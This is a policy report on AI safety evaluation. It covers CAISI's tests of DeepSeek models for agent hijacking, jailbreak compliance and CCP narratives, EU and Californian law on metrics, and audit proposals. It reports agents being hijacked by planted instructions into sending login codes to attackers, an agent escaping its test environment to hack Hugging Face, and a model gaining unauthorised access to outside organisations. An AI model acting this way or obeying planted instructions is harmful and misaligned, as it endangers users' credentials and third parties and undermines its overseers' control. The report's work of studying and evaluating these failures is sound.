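CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. The American models were OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of these four, only gpt-oss is open-weight, like the DeepSeek models. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private tests that it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance. The main safety results were:

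| Measure | What CAISI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | Planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent handled during a simulated task | R1-0528 followed them 12 times as often, on average, as the leading American models |
| Malicious requests | Made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak | R1-0528 answered 94%, the American models 8% |
| Political narratives | Asked politically sensitive questions and looked for misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives in the answers | DeepSeek models echoed four times as many as the American models |

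*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives some of the rates behind these ratios. In one hijacking test, R1 tried to send login codes to an attacker in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. On political questions, V3.1 went along with misleading CCP narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. V3.1's rate was about twice the American rate in English and at least four times it in Chinese. For a business whose customers write in English, the English comparison is more useful than the headline ratio.

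### Which American models to compare

The choice of American model changes the performance result considerably. CAISI later published the scores side by side in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
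| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight, so Lutnick's claim is fair as a comparison of each country's best model. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight, so DeepSeek was often the stronger option for a company that wanted to run a model on its own computers and therefore could not choose GPT-5.

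The security results depend less on this choice. *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, by Hartford, is the most detailed criticism of the evaluation and calls it a political hit piece. Hartford, who builds models without safety restrictions, objects that CAISI left out Llama and Mistral, arguing that they would have shown that open models generally have weaker safeguards. But CAISI did include gpt-oss, which is also open-weight, and it resisted the jailbreak that worked on the DeepSeek models. Being open-weight therefore cannot by itself explain DeepSeek's 94%. Testing Llama and Mistral would still have helped show what is typical of open models, since gpt-oss is only one example.

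The choice of comparison models matters more for hijacking. The 12-fold figure compares DeepSeek with GPT-5 and Opus 4. CAISI found only that gpt-oss was at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, a much weaker claim.

### Downloaded weights or a company's service

CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own computers instead of using DeepSeek's service, so the results show what a business gets if it downloads the model and aren't affected by DeepSeek's filters. Hartford argues that NIST deliberately blurred the difference between running the weights locally and using DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, and he is right that warnings about this don't apply to a local copy. CAISI's main findings also do not include any backdoor or spying by the models. But his objection doesn't refute the security findings, because a hijacked agent can send out passwords wherever it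 runs.

CAISI described this choice in more detail in NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model. It warned that testing through the companies' own services could give different results, especially for security and safeguards. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters and the Chinese models without any. This comparison is realistic for a customer who downloads a model and adds no filters, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from training and how much from filters, which the customer could add.

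DeepSeek's answers on political topics can depend on who hosts the model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. It found that DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but that answers from a version of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. An American company using Amazon's version might never have seen the behaviour that CAISI measured.

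### Whose narratives count

CAISI tested models only for Chinese government narratives. Hartford objects that it did not test American models for American bias, which is a correct but limited objection. Suppose a Chinese model and an American model each repeat 10% of their own government's misleading claims and 2% of the other government's. A test of Chinese claims would make the Chinese model look five times as biased as the American one, and a test of American claims would do the reverse. CAISI's result therefore can't show which models are more politically biased overall.

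In CAISI's defence, nobody had asked it that question. Its task was to look for foreign influence through adversaries' systems, and a test of CCP narratives is the right one for that purpose. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a supporter who said the evaluation confirmed long-standing warnings about Chinese models. The finding also has independent support from China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), which found that R1-0528 gave more answers resembling official statements than the original R1 did. The original had been more willing to explore sensitive questions.

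Neither NIST's announcement nor Ticong's article includes a response from DeepSeek. The company could have pointed out that Chinese law restricts what its models may say. That would explain the behaviour, but the behaviour would be just as relevant to a foreign user.

The language of the questions also matters. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with minimal agreement in Spanish and Arabic. These scores are not comparable with DeepSeek's because CAISI had enlarged the question set since that evaluation. By contrast, *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical censorship in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, based on tests of three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics. The two evaluations tested different systems, and chatbots may have filters that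 downloaded weights lack.

An evaluator can state its political standard openly. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a test in which the company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of questions about China. Ozerov says he judges favourable descriptions of the Chinese government from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. His results were mixed. For example, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered plainly that China violates human rights.

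### How CAISI calculated cost

CAISI reported that DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable American ones. The finding is based on one pair of models, in which GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar results on the 13 performance benchmarks. CAISI measured the cost of finishing tasks, which is more useful than the price per token (a short piece of text), since a model with a lower price per token can cost more overall if it needs many more tokens.

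The result depended on timing. DeepSeek had just released V3.2-Exp, which CAISI did not test. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* reports that this version could cut the cost of running the model by more than half. If V3.1 cost $100 for some amount of work, GPT-5-mini would cost $65. Halving DeepSeek's cost would bring it to $50, 23% less than GPT-5-mini, provided that performance stayed the same and DeepSeek passed on the whole saving. CAISI could hardly have tested a model that had just come out, but a result that one release could reverse was weak support for a general claim about the two countries' models.

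By spring 2026 the cost advantage had shifted to DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* excluded from its cost comparison American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained, and V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

The mix of tasks affects which model is cheaper. V4 Pro cost $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 and $4.50. If both used 1,000 input and 10,000 output tokens on a maths problem, V4 Pro would be 20% cheaper. If both used 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens to answer a short question about a long document, V4 Pro would cost 74% more. Discounts for repeated input would help V4 Pro, because its discounted price was about a fifth of GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI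 used these list prices even though it ran V4 Pro on rented cloud hardware, so the comparison doesn't include the cost of hosting the model oneself.

### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI has not reported the same safety measures each time:

| Evaluation | Safety measures reported | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Hijacking, malicious requests, CCP narratives | Worse than the leading American models on all three |
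| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | CCP narratives | High agreement in Chinese, low in other languages |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | None | Capability and cost only |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Hijacking, malicious requests about hacking and biology | Mixed |

The V4 Pro evaluation shows how much the choice of benchmarks can matter even in an evaluation with no safety tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

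Most of V4 Pro's deficit against Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came from three of CAISI's nine benchmarks, on which V4 Pro averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%. On the other six, V4 Pro averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. CAISI built two of the first three, but that doesn't necessarily indicate bias. Two of those three use tasks that are not public, so developers could not easily train on them, and DeepSeek left all three out of its own report. CAISI's estimate is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, though someone who mainly needs a model for maths would see little difference between the two.

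The GLM-5.2 assessment is the best evidence that CAISI does not simply look for bad results. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI had picked the most effective of 31 attacks separately for each model, using scenarios separate from the final test, which avoided the kind of unequal comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. When CAISI searched for new attacks with an automated system, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

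GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software when the request wasn't openly malicious, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. CAISI added that people who host an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether. Refusal scores are therefore a better guide to how a public chatbot built on the model would behave than to what a determined attacker with the weights could make it do.

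### Results for American models

All four evaluations score American models, but as reference points in a study of a Chinese one. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had also published weaknesses in an American model. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted older hijacking attacks much better than newly designed ones. The American institute worked on this problem with its British counterpart, now called the UK AI Security Institute. They compared methods of attack on one model, so their results could help a developer fix the model without ranking countries.

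CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include evaluating both American and foreign systems. But it must look for malign influence and hidden backdoors specifically in adversaries' systems, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. It also relies on voluntary agreements with developers, which may make it reluctant to publish results that embarrass them.

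Outsiders still have strong reasons to test Chinese models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 31, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run other tests privately.

China's government is also choosing measures. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it has begun building a benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. A buyer in a third country might want to know how often a model repeats misleading claims from either government, but neither has an obvious reason to test for its own.

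## What European and Californian law says about metrics

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) require developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks and report on them, but neither law names a test that a model must pass. Developers choose most of the measures and decide which results are acceptable, although the EU can run its own tests.

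### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. Systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely across the EU market. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent.

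In practice, the law relies on a simpler number. It presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For language models, a common approximation is

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10^25 to train on 17 trillion, which is above it.

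Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

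When the Commission itself designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The annex does not specify which benchmarks to use or how much weight to give them, so the Commission decides case by case.

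### Risks, tests and acceptable results

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until the EU has a harmonised standard, developers can rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list in April 2026. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

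The details are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Every signatory must assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The chapter gives examples to consider, including harm to public mental health, discrimination and non-consensual intimate images. But the developer decides whether any of these is systemic, and a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer could therefore argue that non-consensual intimate images don't qualify, because much simpler tools can also make them.

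The developer also picks the evaluations. The chapter gives question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people only as examples. It is stricter about quality, requiring results to be accurate, reproducible and a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Suggested ways to show this include large enough samples and checks of statistical significance. Developers must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could.

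To decide what is acceptable, the developer defines "systemic risk tiers" for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. If the model reaches the highest tier, the developer has to define a new one, but can choose how much higher to set it. The developer must also add a safety margin and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The chapter gives no numbers for the tiers, the margin or the acceptable level of risk.

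In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that readers should not expect KPIs (key performance indicators) in the final code. The drafters had deliberately left numbers out and strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

### Outside evaluators

Signatories must have independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own testing. An evaluator may not depend on the developer financially or be under its control. However, the developer selects the evaluator and only has to explain its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

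One of the two exceptions applies if the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from small differences that don't matter for the risk. It must also have no known differences in behaviour or safeguards that would noticeably raise the risk. A model released before the code can serve as the reference without undergoing the code's assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no good reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

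This exception makes sense for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested, especially for weapons risks, where a less capable model is usually less dangerous. It is less convincing for loss of control, which also depends on how a model tends to behave. *PropensityBench* found almost no correlation between agents' safety and their capability ratings. A developer may also be unaware of any differences in behaviour if it has barely tested for them.

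After release, developers must normally give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. The evaluators can choose their own tests, although the developer sets the criteria for who gets access.

### What the AI Office can see and test

A signatory must normally give the AI Office a report with all results relevant to a model's systemic risks by the time the model goes on sale. The report must explain how the developer ran and scored each evaluation and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. This makes it harder to hide a poor result from the regulator. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove sensitive commercial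 information from it. The AI Office may have a more detailed version of xAI's framework, so xAI's decision to drop numerical limits from the public version doesn't prove that it broke the code.

The AI Office can request further documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act (2024). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, in which case the regulator chooses the tests.

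Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can request a model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. It can also make the developer switch off logging, which would otherwise let the developer see the test questions and perhaps train on them. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin.

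### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

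Two incidents in the summer of 2026 have raised the question of whether the law covers models still in testing. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU is investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

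Lawyers mentioned in Constantin's article argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading, because it excludes models used for research and development before release. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development too, which suggests that the exemption is narrower. If the lawyers are right, the Act may not apply during some of the periods when a model is most dangerous.

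In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters call on the EU to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, market removal and fines. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, so the EU needs staff who can check evaluation results and computing power figures.

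### California's disclosure law

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year.

In the framework, a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, though it does not have to involve any. The developer can change a threshold as long as it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

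| | EU AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Four named risks and any others the developer identifies as systemic | Catastrophic risks: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Who chooses tests and thresholds | The developer, subject to rules on quality | The developer |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | Optional, but the developer must disclose its use |
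| Government testing | The AI Office can test models itself | The law gives no agency this power |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some of the harms that have caused the most public concern. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice to thousands of people in separate conversations, each incident might be too small to count.

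The strength of California's law is that it turns a company's promises into obligations. Developers may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can take them to court. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague, since "we assess risks carefully" is easier to comply with than a promise to reach a specific score.

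A company can cover both laws in one document. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code but also on SB 53.

### Two legal scores that cannot be compared

Suppose that an invented developer, Larkfield, and a rival both test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks:

| | Larkfield | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 40, written by its own staff | 100, from a public benchmark |
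| Attempts per exercise | One | Five, and one success is enough |
| Result | 30% solved | 62% solved |
| Company's threshold | 50% | 80% |

Each company explains its threshold, hires an independent evaluator and reports that its model is below the threshold. Both companies comply with the European and Californian laws if they meet the other requirements.

Larkfield's model may be the more dangerous one, although it looks safer. If it had a 30% chance of solving each exercise on every independent attempt, it would solve about 83% of them within five attempts, which is above the rival's threshold. If it kept failing the same exercises, extra attempts would not raise its score. Even if Larkfield published a five-attempt result, the exercises might differ in difficulty.

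Real reports differ in similar ways. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers with the code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities. It notes, for example, that some weapons-related tests used five attempts. The AI Office could spot such differences in the full reports it receives, but someone who reads only the public summaries might not.

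### Should the law prescribe metrics?

The best reason not to prescribe metrics is that tests become outdated faster than laws. Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in nearly half of the benchmarks they studied. The code took about nine months to draft, while OpenAI published the system card for its next frontier model seven weeks after shelving the previous one. A poorly chosen metric could also do lasting damage. If the EU had made TruthfulQA a legal requirement in 2024, developers could have met a safety rule largely by making their models more capable. Developers would also have a strong incentive to train models for any public test with legal consequences.

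Regulators also know less about new models than the people who build them. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led work on the code's safety chapter wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. The Commission can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, whose work includes evaluation methods, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

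However, people can compare models only if someone makes developers use the same test. A common test would also stop a developer from picking the test that makes its model look best, or from setting a threshold after seeing the score. These advantages are serious because the public otherwise cannot tell whether "below our threshold" means the same thing at two companies.

Lawmakers could get part of the benefit by prescribing how developers report results instead of which tasks they use. A rule requiring developers to publish the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the threshold with every score would still make sense after a benchmark became saturated. Larkfield's 30% and its rival's 62% would still not be comparable, but readers could see why. For direct comparisons, a regulator could add a small set of private tests and replace them regularly. That requires expert staff, so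 starting with more tests than the regulator can maintain would be unwise.

### How the compute threshold became hard to change

The EU has already written one metric, training compute, into law. This metric is useful because a developer can estimate it before training starts and can't lower it by choosing easier prompts. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the initial threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing.

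A fixed threshold for training compute becomes less accurate as technology improves. Cheaper computing lets more developers cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier, while better training methods achieve the same capabilities with less computing power. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, a model as capable as one that once took 10^25 operations to train would take about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years and fall below the threshold. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it answers, and using more of it can make the model considerably more capable.

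The experts who led the drafting warned about this in July 2025, in a statement accompanying the European Commission's chapter. They had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding measures of capability, or giving developers a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption.

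The EU AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary. Yet the version in force on 27 July 2026, a year after the warning, still set it at 10^25, though lawmakers had amended other parts of the Act.

This is path dependence in law. Developers plan their training and notifications around the threshold, and regulators use it to decide whom to supervise. It stays in place unless someone decides to change it, and any change is likely to meet opposition, because a higher threshold would release some companies from their duties and a lower one would impose them on others.

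California's threshold came from a federal rule that is no longer in force. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but SB 53 uses the same figure in almost the same words. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it.

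Lawmakers could make a metric expire after two years unless someone renews it. Regulators would then have to justify keeping it as well as changing it.

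## Proposals to let outsiders choose the tests

European and Californian law leaves most choices about metrics to developers. Several recent proposals would give outsiders more say. The most direct approach is adversarial selection, in which someone who gains from finding failures, rather than from a good score, chooses the measures or adds to the developer's list. Companies already buy this kind of service in computer security. They hire penetration testers to attack their systems and pay bug bounties to outsiders based on the severity of the flaws they find.

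### Four levels of audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. Auditors would use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors would also examine the company as a whole, because a good result for one product can mislead. For example, a company might run a well-protected public chatbot while its staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards.

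What an audit can establish depends on how long it lasts and what the auditors see, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
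| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records, staff from several teams | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models, training data and decisions | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

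Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They consider AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Audits at the two levels that companies could use soon can therefore catch carelessness but would probably miss a determined attempt to deceive. Someone who reads only that a model "passed an audit" could easily expect more, just as many people wrongly think a financial audit guarantees that there is no fraud.

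The most important rule for the choice of metrics is that auditors may define their own measures and criteria for success or failure. They may also widen the audit's scope if they find something worrying. Repeating OpenAI's tests of the April 2025 GPT-4o update would have confirmed the good scores, but an auditor who could add tests might have measured sycophancy.

### What developers control now

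Today most evaluators get the same access as ordinary users. The few who get more usually work under confidential contracts, and developers have considerable influence over the scope, timing and publication of their work. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely have more than a few weeks and sometimes have only days. Developers may update the model during a test, and they often refuse to promise not to train on the evaluator's questions.

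Developers can also refuse access altogether. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would let the institute test its new models. Yet both companies were expanding their work with other outside evaluators at the time, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026). A developer that can choose among evaluators has some control over the tests even if it never sees the questions.

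Publication is another point of dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and that OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Concern for trade secrets is reasonable, especially when one evaluator works for several rivals, but a company can protect its training methods without being able to veto a finding that its model is unsafe.

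An evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if the developer has no veto. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the developers' position in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025). It supports outside assessments "where appropriate" as a complement to internal ones, which leaves each company to decide when they are appropriate.

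In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. He said that at Anthropic they would have access comparable to its own risk teams' and a right to publish. The company could redact proprietary or security-sensitive details but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes two sceptics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff will find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter. However, Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and keeping auditors at a distance would limit that access.

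### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a client's money may be reluctant to upset the client. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment that depends on the findings and require auditors to disclose financial ties. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and require a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers.

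Under these rules, auditors can still hope to be hired again. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor whose only clients were six frontier developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% of its fees from each. The paper acknowledges that such limits may be hard to meet in so small an industry.

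Money could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or business customers. Insurers want accurate risk estimates because they pay for losses, but they have little reason to look for harms that nobody can claim for. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among the funding options because there is little evidence on how well they work, and they call for urgent research. They also want a body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

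Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations could gain work and influence if the proposal succeeded.

### Registering tests before the results

Prior registration means recording the tests, metrics and success criteria, with a date, before anyone knows the results. Outsiders can then see whether a tester drops an unflattering measure or moves a threshold. Registration would have shown whether xAI set its dishonesty limit before or after it saw Grok 4's score.

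*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require registration and argues that they should. Researchers can register tests even though the field moves quickly. On 25 March 2026, researchers fixed the datasets, 11 test configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), along with a rule for which future models would qualify. They later ran the plan on six models released after that date.

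A tester could still register a plan, abandon the run when it goes badly, and start again. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for checking claims that AI agents have made discoveries, prevents this with an error budget. Each audit uses part of the budget once it begins, even if nobody finishes it.

Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. In 20 independent runs, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To keep the chance of any false pass to at most 5% over up to 20 runs, the tester must make each run strict enough that an unsafe model has only a 0.25% chance of passing (20 × 0.25% = 5%).

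Registration doesn't change who chooses the tests, so a developer can still register an easy one. Auditors shouldn't limit themselves to registered tests, because open-ended attempts to break a model can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. An audit report could present the two kinds of result separately, since open-ended testing can show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

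### Secret questions, public design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, propose keeping a benchmark's questions, answers and scoring rules private, while making public what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. Secret questions make it harder for developers to train on the test. As an example of the problem, the paper cites GPT-4, which solved ten of ten older problems from a programming competition site but none of ten recent ones.

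The SAT, an American university admissions test, already works this way. Its publisher keeps current questions secret but releases the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Scale AI also keeps the questions for its SEAL rankings secret, but it reveals little about the tests' design, so users have to trust the company.

Test questions are harder to keep secret with AI models than with students. Unless the test runs in a secure environment, the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's computers, where the developer could store it. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure environments, contracts that forbid training on the questions, and marker text that would later reveal whether a model had been trained on them.

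Evaluators can also choose tests at random. If an auditor publishes descriptions of ten tests and then randomly draws three, a developer that has prepared its model for only three has a 1 in 120 chance of facing exactly those. The developer would do better to prepare the model for all ten, which is closer to making it safer in general.

Keeping a safety test's scoring rules secret goes too far. The result can depend on whether the test allows one attempt or five, and on whether it scores single messages or whole conversations. Publishing those rules reveals none of the questions. A private test also leaves the choice of measures to whoever builds it, who may be the model's developer.

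### Reporting standards

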